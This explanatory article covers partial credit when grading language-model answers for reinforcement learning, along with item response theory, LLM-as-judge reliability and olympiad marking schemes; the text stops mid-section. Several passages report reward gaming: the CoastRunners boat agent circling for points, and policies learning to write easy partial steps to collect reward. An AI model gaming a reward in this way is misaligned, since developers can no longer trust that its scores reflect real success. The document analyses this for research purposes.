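# Partial credit for near-miss answers when grading AI outputs for training

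## What is partial credit, and what is it for?

Partial credit is a score between zero and full marks, given to work that is only partly right. Examiners have long used it. For example, a pupil who sets up an equation properly but multiplies wrongly might get three marks out of four. Developers train large language models, the systems behind chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude, partly by scoring their answers and adjusting the model so that high-scoring answers come up more often. They therefore have to decide how much credit, if any, to give an answer that is almost right.

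A *near miss* is an answer that fails the full standard but comes close to meeting it in some stated respect. The respect has to be stated because an answer can be close in one way and far off in another.

### How a model learns from scores

A language model writes one token (a word or a piece of a word) at a time, drawing each from probabilities it computes from the text so far. It may therefore answer the same question differently each time. Researchers call the model being trained a *policy*, meaning a probability distribution over possible outputs for each prompt, and reinforcement learning changes that distribution. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) summarizes the approach as generating several attempts, evaluating them with some outside signal, and raising the probability of the successful ones.

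Verma (2026), in *What Broke & Why*, a practitioner's book about failed training runs, describes the training loop of GRPO (Group Relative Policy Optimization), a widely used algorithm. The trainer draws a batch of prompts, and the policy writes several complete answers to each one, called a *rollout group*. A *grader* gives every answer a number, the *reward*. The algorithm subtracts the group's average reward from each answer's reward and rescales the difference to get the answer's *advantage*. It then changes the policy's weights slightly to make the tokens of above-average answers more probable and those of below-average answers less probable, with a cap on how far one step can go. The loop then repeats with the updated policy.

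In this loop, the policy learns only from differences between the scores of its own attempts, and it receives no model answer to copy.

The grader may be a person, a program or another language model. *Deep Reinforcement Learning* lists exact-answer checkers, compilers, unit tests and proof checkers among the programs, and also describes hybrids that run the tests first and then use a learned judge to assess style. Every grader has to turn its verdict into a number. *ReSyn* (2026) uses the simplest rule, a *binary reward*, which is 1 if the checker judges the solution correct and 0 otherwise. A *graded reward* also allows values in between. A reliable checker does not settle which kind to use. *A Cheap Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) points out that being able to compare an answer with a known solution does not determine what to reward or by how much.

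### One problem, five answers

A school problem might read, "A jar holds 64 sweets, 16 of them red. If you take out one sweet at random, what is the probability that it is not red? Show your working, and give your answer as a fraction in lowest terms."

The answer is 3/4. Suppose the policy writes these five attempts:

- Correct: "64 − 16 = 48 sweets are not red, and 48/64 = 3/4."
- Slip: "64 − 16 = 58 sweets are not red, and 58/64 = 29/32."
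- Lucky: "The chance of red is 16/64. Cancel the 6s to get 1/4. So the answer is 1 − 1/4 = 3/4."
- Unfinished: "64 − 16 = 48 sweets are not red."
- Nonsense: "The rainbow has seven colours and six of them are not red, so 6/7."

Models do produce lucky answers like this one. In *Curing "Miracle Steps" in LLM Mathematical Reasoning with Rubric Rewards*, Mang, Chen and colleagues (2025) use the cancelled 6s to illustrate "numerical coincidence", one of six ways in which a small model trained only on final answers got the right result by bad reasoning. They counted 22 cases of it. The most common failing, with 34 cases, was applying an operation without checking that it was allowed, such as dividing by x when x might be zero. Larger models also reached right answers by bad reasoning. On 32 questions chosen because the small model's right answers had all relied on faulty reasoning, the share of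 such false positives was 4 out of 29 for GPT-5-thinking and 12 out of 25 for o4-mini, both leading models in 2025. Choosing the questions this way pushes those rates up, so they are weak evidence about ordinary questions.

Which of the four imperfect answers counts as almost right depends on what the grader measures. The requirements in the table are that the answer contains some working, ends in a fraction in lowest terms, and has the right value.

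| Answer | Distance from 3/4 | Method | Requirements met | Repair needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correct | 0 | sound | 3 of 3 | none |
| Slip | 0.16 | sound, with one wrong subtraction | 2 of 3 | correct the 58s, redo the fraction |
| Lucky | 0 | right plan, one false step | 3 of 3 | replace one phrase |
| Unfinished | no value given | sound as far as it goes | 1 of 3 | add one line |
| Nonsense | 0.11 | none | 2 of 3 | start again |

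Scoring by closeness in value gives the nonsense answer more credit than the slip. That is absurd here, because nobody wants a probability that is close to the right one only by chance. For other tasks, closeness in value is nearly all that matters. When a model has to draw a box around an object in a picture, a common score is the area its box shares with the right box, divided by the total area the two boxes cover. Verma rates the risk of gaming this score as low, since more overlap is essentially what the user wants, but warns that scoring a mathematical answer by closeness can reward a wrong process that happens to produce a nearby number.

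Judging closeness by method reverses the order, so the answer with the slip ranks first and the nonsense answer gets nothing. Two examiners could still disagree about the answers in the middle, because one might penalize a false step more than a missing one. A grader that scores the steps gives what *VeriGate* (2026) calls a process reward, as opposed to an outcome reward for only the final result.

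Another method is to count the requirements a response meets. *Soft-SVeRL* (2026) describes a checklist reward that averages yes-or-no judgments, so a response meeting two of three requirements gets 2/3 rather than zero. This suits instructions such as "write a short description and avoid the word *travel*", where each item matters to the user in its own right. On the jar problem, it gives the lucky answer full marks and gives both the slip and the nonsense answer 2/3, because two of the three items concern form and all three count equally.

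The lucky answer also needs the smallest edit to become correct, since replacing "cancel the 6s" with "divide top and bottom by 16" makes the argument valid. The slip needs more changes because its wrong number carries through the rest of the calculation. Size of edit is a natural measure for computer programs, but it leaves out the work of finding where the edit goes, and a one-character bug can take an afternoon to find. In a 2025 Stack Overflow survey, 66% of developers picked "AI solutions that are almost right, but not quite" as a problem they encounter, and 45.2% said that debugging AI-written code takes more time, according to ADTmag's *Stack Overflow Survey* (2026).

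A binary reward avoids these comparisons by sorting answers into pass and fail, though someone still has to decide what passes. Math problems are usually graded only on the final number. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards Implicitly Incentivizes Correct Reasoning in Base LLMs* (2025) makes this explicit by defining one variable for whether the reasoning is correct and another for whether the answer is correct, then setting the reward equal to the second. On the jar problem, the correct and lucky answers score 1 and the other three score 0. The group's average is 0.4, so training makes the first two answers more likely, by the same amount, and the other three less likely.

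Now suppose a grader marks mainly on method and gives 1 to the correct answer, 0.7 to the slip, 0.4 each to the lucky and unfinished answers, and 0 to the nonsense. The average is 0.5, so training now makes the slip more likely and the lucky answer less likely, even though the lucky answer has the right number and the slip doesn't.

### A score as evidence and a score as incentive

On a pupil's final exam, giving 0.7 to the answer with the slip seems fair. The pupil can probably do problems of this kind, and a zero would hide that. The score is evidence of an ability that the marking doesn't change.

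Researchers use scores on finished language models in the same way, and one well-known dispute was about partial credit. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022) described abilities that were absent in small models and appeared abruptly in larger ones. Schaeffer and colleagues replied in 2023 that the abruptness might come from the scoring, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) recounts. An exact-match test gives no credit unless the whole answer is right, while smoother measures, such as the probability that the model assigns to the correct tokens, improve steadily with scale. The 2022 paper had already rescored three tasks with measures that give credit for partial resemblance to the target text. The jump remained in all three, so exact matching cannot fully explain it in those tasks. The paper did not rescore word unscrambling this way, because credit for partly matching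 text makes no sense there. Whoever is right about emergence, rescoring changed the graphs but not the models.

Once a score is used in training, it acts as an incentive, and the model being scored changes in response. *Faulty reward functions in the wild* (Clark and Amodei, OpenAI, 2016) describes an agent trained on CoastRunners, a boat-racing game that gives points for hitting targets along the route but none directly for progress around the course. OpenAI had assumed that a player's score would reflect the goal of finishing the race, which is a reasonable assumption for people who are trying to race. The agent instead found a lagoon where it could circle and hit three targets each time they reappeared. It caught fire, crashed into other boats and went the wrong way, but scored on average 20 percent higher than human players.

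Points for targets are a kind of partial credit for racing. Krakovna, Uesato and colleagues (2020), in *Specification gaming*, use the boat to show that rewards along the way can make a task easier to learn but can also change which behaviour is best. "Potential-based" rewards avoid this change because, roughly, going round in a circle earns nothing overall.

Economists have studied the same conflict in classrooms, where students also respond to how they are graded. *Optimal Grading* (Zubrickas, 2015) models a teacher who wants students to learn and students who want grades that signal their ability to employers. If employers cannot observe how a particular teacher grades, the rule that produces the most learning gives the ablest students the same grade, which hides differences in ability among them. If employers can observe the rule, then under certain conditions the rule that produces the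 most learning also separates students perfectly by ability. *Grading exams* (Dubey and Geanakoplos, 2010) considers students who care mainly about their rank, and finds that coarse grades such as A, B and C often motivate them better than exact marks do. These results do not carry over directly to language models, which do not have careers to pursue. But they show that the most informative scale need not be the most motivating one, even when the teacher measures knowledge without error.

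Razin, Wang and colleagues (2025) report a comparable result for language models in *What Makes a Reward Model a Good Teacher?*, which studies graders that are themselves trained models. Developers usually judge such a grader by its accuracy, the share of answer pairs it ranks in the right order. They proved that a perfectly accurate grader can still train a policy extremely slowly if it gives nearly equal scores to the answers the policy is likely to write. A less accurate grader that spreads those scores further apart can do better.

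### Telling failures apart, and paying for them

The main argument for partial credit in training is that binary rewards leave out information. In *Hybrid Reinforcement*, Tao, Kulikov and colleagues (2025) accept that zero-or-one checkers are reliable, but object that they treat all wrong answers alike and that a model learns nothing from a group of answers that all get the same score.

Suppose a weaker policy attempts the jar problem five times and writes the slip once, the unfinished answer twice and nonsense twice. The final-number check gives all five answers zero, so every score equals the average and the policy gets no training signal. Under the method marks, the scores are 0.7, 0.4, 0.4, 0 and 0, with an average of 0.3, so training moves the policy away from nonsense and towards answers that use subtraction. Verma compares the binary reward to a cliff, flat at the bottom and the top,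 and the graded reward to a ramp.

The same numbers also illustrate the main argument against partial credit, because training has made two kinds of wrong answer more likely. These answers are useful steps, as a supporter of partial credit would argue, if the policy moves on from them to correct ones. It may not, because the first line of the working is easy to write and earns 0.4 every time. Verma warns that a reward with a range gives a model more ways to raise its score without getting more answers right.

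Partial credit can stall learning even when the policy isn't gaming the reward. Shang, Strauss and colleagues (2026), in *When Errors Can Be Beneficial*, proved in a simplified setting that a policy can get stuck near a mediocre output for an arbitrarily long time, even when the reward ranks every output correctly. This can happen when the mediocre output scores above the policy's current average and starts out far more likely than the best one. Giving the mediocre output a low score can then speed up learning. The effect of partial credit depends on what the policy can already do, so Shang and colleagues do not conclude that it is a mistake in general. If a policy never reaches 3/4, the 0.4 for an unfinished answer may be part of the only signal it gets. If it reaches 3/4 once in twenty attempts, that 0.4 may keep it from getting there more often.

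## What does a middle score tell a grader about ability?

A mark of one out of two is some evidence of how much mathematics a pupil knows. Psychometricians, who study the statistics of mental tests, have worked since the 1960s on how strong that evidence is. Their main tool is *item response theory*, a family of formulas that give the probability of each score on a question (an "item") for a test-taker of a given ability. Statisticians fit the formulas to a table of scores to estimate each test-taker's ability. The test-taker can be a policy as well as a pupil, and in 2026 several research groups applied the theory to language models that grade.

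### Questions with two outcomes

The simplest formula is the Rasch model of 1960, named after the Danish mathematician Georg Rasch. Penfield (2014), in *An NCME Instructional Module on Polytomous Item Response Theory Models*, gives it as

$$P(\text{right}) = \frac{\exp(\theta - b)}{1 + \exp(\theta - b)}$$

Here θ (theta) is the test-taker's ability, b is the question's difficulty, and exp means the number e, about 2.718, raised to the power in brackets. Ability and difficulty are measured on the same scale, and the probability of a correct answer depends only on the difference between them. A test-taker whose ability equals the difficulty has a 0.5 probability of answering correctly. The probability rises to 0.73 if ability is one unit above the difficulty and falls to 0.27 if it is one unit below.

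A question is most useful for measuring people whose ability is close to its difficulty, since almost everyone far above that level gets it right and almost everyone far below gets it wrong. Statisticians measure this usefulness as *information*, which for a Rasch question is the probability of a right answer times the probability of a wrong one. It peaks at 0.25 when ability equals difficulty and falls to 0.10 when they are two units apart. Information from separate questions adds up, and the standard error of an ability estimate is roughly 1 divided by the square root of the total.

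In the Rasch model, every question separates strong from weak test-takers equally well. A common extension multiplies (θ − b) by a slope, a, which is larger for questions that separate them better.

### Adding a middle mark

Psychometricians call a question with more than two ordered scores a *polytomous item*. In *Estimation of Latent Ability Using a Response Pattern of Graded Scores*, Samejima (1969) argued for them because a test of deep reasoning has time for only a few hard questions, and marking each one right or wrong throws away much of the evidence. In her view, the score should depend on how close the reasoning came to the goal.

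Her data came from 883 junior high school students near Tokyo in 1960. In one puzzle, they had to work out which digit each letter stood for in an arithmetic problem. Of the students, 202 solved it, 187 found the first two digits and got no further, and 494 scored zero. Right-or-wrong marking would give the 187 the same score as the 494.

Samejima's *graded response model* sets a boundary between each score and the next, and treats whether the test-taker got at least the higher score as a separate right-or-wrong question. The probability of scoring exactly 1 is then the probability of scoring at least 1 minus the probability of scoring at least 2. The boundaries have to rise in order, because nobody can be more likely to score at least 2 than at least 1.

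Masters (1982), in *A Rasch Model for Partial Credit Scoring*, took a different route and compared only neighbouring scores. Consider the test-takers who scored either 0 or 1, and ignore everyone else. Within that group, the chance of having scored 1 follows the Rasch model. The same holds for those who scored 1 or 2, with a different difficulty, and so on up the scale. Together these comparisons fix the probability of every score:

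$$P(X = x) = \frac{\exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{x} (\theta - b_k)\right)}{1 + \sum_{r=1}^{m} \exp\left(\sum_{k=1}^{r} (\theta - b_k)\right)}$$

- X is the test-taker's score on the question, x is the score whose probability the formula gives, and m is the top score.
- θ is the test-taker's ability.
- b_k is the *threshold* between scores k − 1 and k, meaning the ability at which those two scores are equally likely. Many writers call it a step difficulty.
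- k counts the thresholds up to a given score, and r runs through the scores from 1 to m.

When x is 0, the sum in the numerator has no terms, so the numerator is exp(0), or 1. The denominator adds up the numerators for all the scores, which makes the probabilities sum to 1.

Suppose a grader marks the jar problem 0 for nothing useful, 1 for finding that 48 sweets are not red without reaching the answer, and 2 for 3/4. Let the thresholds be −1 and 1, and take a test-taker of ability 0. The three numerators are:

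- Score 0: 1
- Score 1: exp(0 − (−1)) = exp(1) = 2.72
- Score 2: exp((0 − (−1)) + (0 − 1)) = exp(0) = 1

The terms for the three scores add up to 4.72, so the probabilities are 0.21, 0.58 and 0.21. Samejima's model with boundaries at −1 and 1 and a slope of 1 would give 0.27, 0.46 and 0.27. The numbers −1 and 1 therefore mean different things in the two models, as Masters showed in his paper.

Masters's model gives each question its own thresholds because almost-right options on different questions need not be equally close to right, as explained in *Partial Credit model*, a manual page for Winsteps, a program that fits these models. A question with several thresholds can still have a single overall difficulty. In *The Partial Credit Model and the One-Item Rating Scale Model*, Linacre places it at the ability where the top and bottom scores are equally likely, which is 0 in the worked example.

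Under Masters's formula, a mark counts the same whichever question it comes from, so two middle marks on two questions indicate the same ability as a full mark on one and a zero on the other. Muraki's 1992 paper, *A Generalized Partial Credit Model*, gives each question its own slope, so that marks count for more on questions that distinguish more sharply between levels of ability. His version fitted mathematics results from the National Assessment of Educational Progress, a US testing programme, better than Masters's did.

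### Letting the data rank the wrong answers

All three models require someone to rank the answers beforehand. *Estimating item parameters and latent ability when responses are scored* (Bock, 1972) removed that requirement with the nominal model. It gives each possible answer a slope and a constant, and the probability of an answer is proportional to exp(slope × θ + constant). The constant sets how common the answer is. Answers with higher slopes become relatively more popular as ability (θ) rises, so the estimated slopes rank the answers.

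Penfield works through a multiple-choice question whose correct option has a slope of 0 and whose three wrong options have slopes of −1.5, −2.0 and −1.5. The option with a slope of −2.0 attracts the weakest test-takers. The other two wrong options have equal slopes but different constants, so one is about 2.7 times as popular as the other at every level of ability. Which of these two a test-taker chooses therefore gives no information about ability, and a grader measuring ability has no reason to mark them differently, even if the answers look very different.

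Muraki showed that the partial credit model is a special case of Bock's model in which the slopes go up in equal steps, such as 0, 1 and 2. So a grader who gives a near miss exactly half marks is assuming that its slope is halfway between those of a worthless answer and a perfect one. If the estimated slopes were 0, 1.5 and 2, the near miss would be worth three quarters of full marks as evidence of ability.

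This flexibility requires more data, because the nominal model has two numbers to estimate for each answer beyond the first. Penfield also notes that the model does not account for guessing, since it implies that the weakest test-takers almost never pick the right option.

### How much the middle mark adds

Samejima's general formula for information takes each possible score, squares the rate at which its probability changes with ability, divides by the probability, and adds up the results. In Masters's model this equals the variance of the score. In the worked example the average score is 1, and scores of 0 and 2 are each one mark from the average and each have probability 0.21, so the information is 0.42. If the grader turns every 1 into a 0, the information drops to 0.27. Estimating an ability near 0 with a standard error of half a unit would take 10 such questions with the middle mark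 and 15 without it.

The middle mark adds much more information about weak test-takers than about strong ones. At ability 2, the information rises only from 0.22 to 0.23, but at ability −2 it rises nearly sixfold, from 0.04 to 0.23. A test-taker that weak gets full marks about once in 75 attempts, so a grader who counts only full marks learns very little. A grader using only the final-number check would likewise learn little about the weaker policy on the jar problem, whose five attempts all scored zero.

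Samejima proved that splitting a score category in two never lowers the information, but the gain from a finer scale can be tiny. In another of her tasks, students had to discover the rule behind a classification of figures and apply it to 18 new ones. She gave a score of 3 to the 392 students who got all 18 right, 2 to the 67 who got 17, 1 to the 20 who got 16, and 0 to the 404 who did worse. The two middle groups added less information than the single middle group in the letter puzzle, because the boundaries between the scores were so close together. The lowest and highest boundaries were 0.34 units apart, against 0.81 in the puzzle. In a calculation with six invented questions, she also found that adding the first middle category brought an especially large gain, and adding the next brought less. Her proof assumes that the fitted model is true and its parameters are known exactly, so it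 does not cover a grader who applies a finer scale carelessly.

### Thresholds out of order

If we swap the thresholds in the worked example, the first becomes 1 and the second becomes −1. A score of 1 is then more likely than 0 only for abilities above 1, and more likely than 2 only for abilities below −1. No ability satisfies both conditions, so the middle score is never the most likely. Psychometricians call such thresholds *disordered*.

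| Thresholds | Chance of 0, 1 and 2 at ability 0 | Information with the middle mark | Information from full marks only | Gain from the middle mark |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| −1, then 1 | 0.21, 0.58, 0.21 | 0.42 | 0.27 | 58% |
| 1, then −1 | 0.42, 0.16, 0.42 | 0.84 | 0.73 | 16% |

The disordered question is more informative near the centre of the ability range. It is nearly all-or-nothing, so a small rise in ability moves many test-takers by two marks. The middle mark contributes little to this advantage, which disappears away from the centre. At abilities of 2 and −2, the disordered question gives 0.11 units of information and the ordered one gives 0.23.

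Researchers have long disputed what disordered thresholds show about a marking scheme. David Andrich, whose 1978 rating scale model Masters extended, regards them as a sign that the scheme has failed. In his reading, a score counts the thresholds a test-taker has passed, so a 1 means passing the first and failing the second. If the first threshold is at 1 and the second at −1, that would require an ability both above 1 and below −1, which is impossible. His example is a scale of fail, pass, credit and distinction. If the upper two thresholds were reversed, a student on the border between pass and credit would be more able than one on the border between credit and distinction, contrary to the intended order of the grades.

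Muraki disagreed, arguing that the thresholds need not be in order because each one compares only two neighbouring scores. The model still describes ordered scores when the thresholds are reversed, because as ability rises, a score of 1 becomes more likely relative to 0, and 2 becomes more likely relative to 1, wherever the thresholds lie.

In *Some Considerations on the Partial Credit Model*, Verhelst and Verstralen argue that it is also unjustified to conclude from a low second threshold that the second step of the problem is easy. Penfield describes a different model, the sequential Rasch model, for problems that people actually solve in steps. In that model, only those who succeed at the first step attempt the second.

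The sequential model also shows how a sensible marking scheme can produce disordered thresholds. Suppose a problem needs a hard insight, of difficulty 1, followed by a routine calculation, of difficulty −1. At ability 0, 73% of test-takers miss the insight and score 0. Most of the other 27% finish the calculation, so 20% of all test-takers score 2 and 7% score 1. To reproduce these figures at that ability, the partial credit model needs thresholds of 2.3 and −1, which are badly disordered. The scores are still in the right order, because the people who scored 1 had the insight that those who scored 0 missed.

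Samejima's figure task looks like a real example of this. Most of the 883 students either found the rule or didn't, and only 87 landed in between. Masters's model would almost certainly give disordered thresholds for those counts, but Samejima's can't because it forces its boundaries into order. Disorder alone therefore shows that few people get the middle score, but not that the score ranks them wrongly.

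Andrich's warning sign is still useful, because a muddled scoring scheme can also produce it. A tester can check whether the scheme is muddled by looking at how people do on the rest of the test. If the scheme is sound, those who scored 1 on this question should do better elsewhere than those who scored 0, and worse than those who scored 2. Fitting Bock's model checks this more formally, because it lets the middle score's slope fall outside the range of the other two.

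If the middle score fails the check, the tester should merge it with a neighbour or move it in the ranking. If it passes, merging only loses information. In the worked example, treating 1 as 0 loses 37% of the information at ability 0 when the thresholds are in order, and 13% when they are reversed. A tester with little data may accept the smaller loss, because a few answers aren't enough to estimate a threshold reliably. Penfield cites research in which partial credit model estimates became stable with samples of around 300 people.

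### What a middle mark takes for granted

These calculations rest on assumptions that a marking scheme may not meet, the most basic being that the scores reflect a single ability. The jar problem requires turning a question into a subtraction and then subtracting correctly. If these are separate skills, one test-taker may score 1 for a good plan with bad arithmetic and another may score 1 for good arithmetic with a bad plan, so no single number can describe what either of them can do.

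For a middle score to measure an ability, higher scores must also go with more of that ability. The partial credit model assumes this, so fitting the model can't show that the assumption is false. It is false for some kinds of partial credit. For example, the share of tests that a program passes can rank programs in the wrong order.

Samejima also assumed that, once a person's ability is known, their result on one question does not help predict their result on another. Repeated attempts at one problem violate this assumption. A policy that misreads "not red" may make the same mistake in every attempt, so twenty attempts at the jar problem provide much less information about its ability in probability than one attempt at each of twenty problems.

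Finally, thresholds and slopes describe the test-takers who supplied the data. Among pupils, writing "48 sweets are not red" may be a good sign, because most who can write it are close to solving the problem. A policy that earns reward for that line can learn to write it every time. The first threshold then drops for that policy while its ability stays the same, so a score of 1 no longer indicates the ability it did among pupils.

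### When the grader is a language model

The models above take the score as given, but in training another language model often assigns it. Choi, Park and colleagues (2026), in *Diagnosing the Reliability of LLM-as-a-Judge via Item Response Theory*, used Samejima's graded response model to test such graders. They treated the texts or images being graded as the test-takers, quality as ability, and each wording of the grading prompt as a question. They used four wordings for each criterion: the original, one with typing errors, one with extra line breaks, and one with a few synonyms. All four have the same meaning, so a good grader should behave the same way under each.

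The researchers tested seven models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.5 Flash, which are now well behind the best. The models graded summaries, conversations, chatbot answers and generated images on 20 criteria in all. The researchers measured how much the spread of quality among items with the same score varied from one wording to another, and set 10% as the acceptable limit. They also measured reliability, the share of the variation in estimated quality that reflects differences between items rather than estimation error, and set 0.7 as the minimum.

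No grader met both standards on every criterion. GPT-4o met them on three of the four criteria for summaries and on none of the six for images. On images, all seven graders had high reliability but were sensitive to prompt wording, so trivial edits could change what a given score meant.

Choi and colleagues also varied the number of possible scores. The conversation benchmark originally used three-point scales, which have one middle score. Graders' reliability in judging whether a reply sounded natural ranged from 0.57 to 0.87 with three points and from 0.91 to 0.95 with five. Seven points did not consistently improve reliability further, and for one grader, Llama 4 Maverick, it fell from 0.94 to 0.81. This fits Samejima's calculation that the first extra categories help most.

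High reliability here means mainly that a grader scores consistently across four nearly identical prompts. Because all four go to the same model, the scores are not independent. If the model wrongly favors long replies, it will probably do so under all four wordings, and the analysis will count that bias as quality. Comparing the results with human scores is a harder test. For the coherence of summaries, the quality estimated from the graders' scores rose steadily with the human score, although the graders used the scale differently. For the visual quality of one set of edited images, the estimates levelled off or fell as the human score rose. Choi and colleagues suggest that the graders and the humans were judging different things in that case.

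A grader may also fall back on the middle score when an answer is hard to grade. In *Estimating LLM Grading Ability and Response Difficulty in Automatic Short Answer Grading*, Cong, Hahn and colleagues (2026) had 17 small open-weight models grade two sets of students' short science answers that experts had already labelled. The models chose among five labels: correct, partially correct but incomplete, contradictory, irrelevant, and outside the subject. The researchers fitted an extended Rasch model, which treated each grader as a test-taker and each student answer as a question that the grader gets right by choosing the experts' label. They sorted the answers into five groups by how hard they were to grade.

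Accuracy fell sharply on the hardest group. On one dataset, Gemma-3-12B got 16.6% of those labels right and Llama-3.1-8B got 2.1%. Some drop was inevitable, because the researchers had identified the hard answers from these same graders' mistakes. More informatively, as answers became harder to grade, the models increasingly gave the "partially correct" label to answers from all four other categories, while often marking hard answers that really were partially correct as fully correct. A middle score from such a grader on a difficult answer may therefore reflect the grader's uncertainty more than the answer's merit. This would matter most where grading is hardest, as with mathematical proofs. The study scored each label only as right or wrong, and Cong and colleagues name polytomous models, which handle more than two outcomes, as a next step.

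The same group used one in another study, *Evaluating LLM-as-a-Judge Beyond Score Alignment* (Cong, Hahn and colleagues, 2026), which compared 17 language models with eight human raters on 1,600 news summaries, each rated from 1 to 5 for coherence, consistency, fluency and relevance. Their statistical model compares neighbouring scores as Masters's does, but it also subtracts the rater's strictness and the criterion's severity, so a strict rater's 3 can count as much as a lenient rater's 4. They fitted it separately to the humans' ratings and the language models' ratings.

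The two panels' estimates of summary quality had a correlation of 0.37. When the comparison was restricted to the three human experts and the seven largest language models, the rank correlation was 0.69. The researchers then looked at which ratings were furthest from the fitted model's predictions, as a sign of cases that were hard to judge. The panels barely agreed on which cases these were, with a correlation of 0.15 in the full comparison and a rank correlation of 0.09 in the restricted one. Eight human ratings give a noisy measure of difficulty, which pulls correlations towards zero, but noise does not easily explain the differences between criteria. The language models had trouble with 75% of the consistency ratings and 35% of the coherence ratings, compared with 51% and 57% for the humans. A language model may therefore match people on average but still be unreliable on cases that people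 find easy.

One possible remedy is to replace the middle score with several yes-or-no questions. Cong and colleagues suggest this for grading science answers, and *Rubric-Calibrated Preferences* (Schmidt, Crisostomi and colleagues, 2026) does something similar for search results. Its grader answers five questions of increasing strictness, from whether a document is on the right topic to whether it treats the topic in depth. A two-outcome model with slopes then estimates each question's difficulty. On one collection of searches, the difficulties were −2.57, −2.00, −0.25, 0.71 and 4.12. Counting the yeses would treat all five steps as equal, although the gap between the first two questions is 0.6 units and the gap between the last two is 3.4.

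Schmidt and colleagues used these answers to put scores from different searches on a common scale. The correlation between a search's average score and the average grade from human annotators rose from 0.54 to 0.80. The order of the documents within each search did not change, because the grader had already set it by comparing them directly. All of the gain therefore came from making scores comparable between searches.

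## How do human examiners decide what a near miss is worth?

Examiners seldom have enough data to estimate how much ability a partial mark indicates. They usually use their judgment to decide its value and write it into a marking scheme, or *rubric*, which lists what earns or loses marks. The choice of scheme can change which of two pupils ranks higher.

### Marking the whole or the parts

Examiners using a *holistic* rubric read the whole answer and pick the level of quality that fits it best, while those using an *analytic* rubric mark each part separately and add up the results.

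Suppose the jar still holds 64 sweets, 16 of them red, but now you take one at random, put it back and take another. What is the probability that neither is red? The answer is 3/4 × 3/4 = 9/16. Two pupils write:

- Ana: "64 − 16 = 58 are not red. 58/64 = 29/32. 29/32 × 29/32 = 841/1024."
- Ben: "64 − 16 = 48 are not red. 48/64 = 3/4. 3/4 + 3/4 = 3/2."

Ana makes a slip in the first line but does everything after it correctly. Ben subtracts correctly but adds where he should multiply, and doesn't notice that his answer is more than 1, which is impossible for a probability.

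An analytic scheme for a three-step problem might offer six marks, with one for the method and one for the number in each step. A holistic scheme might give six marks for a complete answer, four for a sound method with a slip, two for a partly sound method and zero for an answer with nothing useful.

| Scheme (out of 6) | Ana | Ben |
|---|---|---|
| Analytic, every number must be right | 3 | 4 |
| Analytic, with follow-through | 5 | 4 |
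| Holistic | 4 | 2 |

In the first row, Ana loses the number mark three times for one bad subtraction and scores lower than Ben. In the second row, the examiner checks whether her later numbers are right given her 58, so she loses only one mark. British examiners call these "follow-through" or "error carried forward" marks. They take longer to award because the examiner has to redo the calculation with the wrong number. Examiners usually withhold some of them if the slip has made the rest of the question easier. If Ana had decided that all 64 sweets were not red, her last step would have been 1 × 1, which doesn't test whether she can multiply fractions.

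Examiners can also cap the total when an essential part is missing. An examiner who thinks multiplying the probabilities is the main skill being tested could allow at most 2 marks for an answer that doesn't do it. Ben's total with follow-through would then drop from 4 to 2, and Ana's would stay at 5.

Examiners can also give partial credit for one particular wrong answer. On one question, the British Informatics Olympiad (2021) gave five marks for the answer 84 and three for 72, presumably because the setters knew which mistake led to 72. The mark scheme gave nothing for 83, although it is closer to 84. Another question asked for four strings of letters. Three correct strings earned one mark out of three, but any incorrect string reduced the score to zero, which stopped contestants from collecting marks by listing guesses.

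### Up from zero or down from full marks

An examiner who starts from full marks and takes off one for each error would also give Ana 5. But this method would give full marks to a blank page, which contains no errors, so it only makes sense once the examiner has decided that the answer is essentially complete.

Olympiad markers first read the whole solution to see whether its strategy works. The United Kingdom Mathematics Trust describes the procedure in its *British Mathematical Olympiad Round 1 2025 Markers' report*. Each problem carries 10 marks. If the strategy works, the marker starts near 10 and deducts for miscalculations, missing cases and flaws in the logic. If it doesn't, the marker starts at 0 and adds up to 4 marks for useful insights or special cases. Many of the schemes therefore cannot produce a 5. The Trust contrasts this with GCSE and A-level, the main school exams in England,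 which often give credit for separate techniques whether or not they fit into a longer argument.

Under these rules, a right answer can score badly. In problem 3 of the 2025 paper, candidates had to find the number of ways to reassemble a square cut into L-shaped pieces. Many got the correct answer, 2025, but received less than half marks because they assumed that the pieces must sit inside one another. In problem 2, many candidates divided an equation by x − y without considering that it might be zero. That case has no real solutions, so they missed no answers by ignoring it, but the markers regarded ruling it out as a vital part of the question.

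*Guidance for problem captains* (Chen, 2025) gives more detailed instructions to people who write rubrics for the US Ersatz Math Olympiad (USEMO), a contest for school students. Each problem is worth 7 points. Essentially solved problems get 5 to 7, and unsolved ones get 0 to 2. To keep these groups apart, graders often don't simply add the points for each part. For a problem in two halves, they may use a rule called "2 + 2 = 7", under which either half alone earns 2 points and both together earn 7. A rubric may also list four opening observations worth 1 point each but cap their total at 2.

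The credit for a step can therefore depend on the rest of the answer. An examiner may deduct a point if an otherwise complete proof by induction omits the easy base case, but need not award a point for the base case alone, since it is almost useless without the rest of the proof.

Chen's sample rubrics also show how graders set the size of a deduction. On a 2019 algebra problem, a complete solution lost 1 point for a minor error and 2 for a more significant one that was still easy to fix. Graders there judged how near a solution was by how hard it would be to repair. On a 2021 number theory problem, stating the correct set of solutions without proof earned no points.

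### The nearly empty middle

The Putnam Competition, for undergraduates in the United States and Canada, has twelve problems worth 10 points each. Kedlaya, Savitt and Walden described its marking to students in 2017, in *A Conversation About the Putnam Competition*. Kedlaya, who had graded for the contest, said graders used only the scores 0, 1, 2, 8, 9 and 10. Walden, who helped write the problems, added that scores from 3 to 7 were discouraged but no longer forbidden.

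The published results are consistent with this. *The William Lowell Putnam Mathematical Competition*, a web archive of the contest, has a table of the top scorers of 2014 with no score from 3 to 7 on any problem. The Mathematical Association of America, which runs the contest, published a similar table in its *2025 Putnam Announcement of Winners* (2026). Of the 3,556 solutions handed in by the top 507 participants, five scored 4, 5 or 6. Another 124 scored 3, but 93 of those were for a single problem, so graders seem to make exceptions when a problem warrants one.

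The International Mathematical Olympiad (IMO), the world championship for school students, has no such rule, but its marks follow a similar pattern. *Report on the 65th Annual International Mathematical Olympiad* (Bajnok, Berman and Treviño, 2025) lists the 2024 scores for each problem. The 609 contestants received 3,654 marks, each from 0 to 7. Of these, 46% were 0, 31% were 7, and only 3% were 3 or 4.

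Contest organisers give three reasons for allowing few scores in the middle of the scale. The first is speed. Putnam graders mark about 3,000 papers in a weekend, and Kedlaya understood that having fewer options makes each decision quicker, though he said his understanding was not authoritative.

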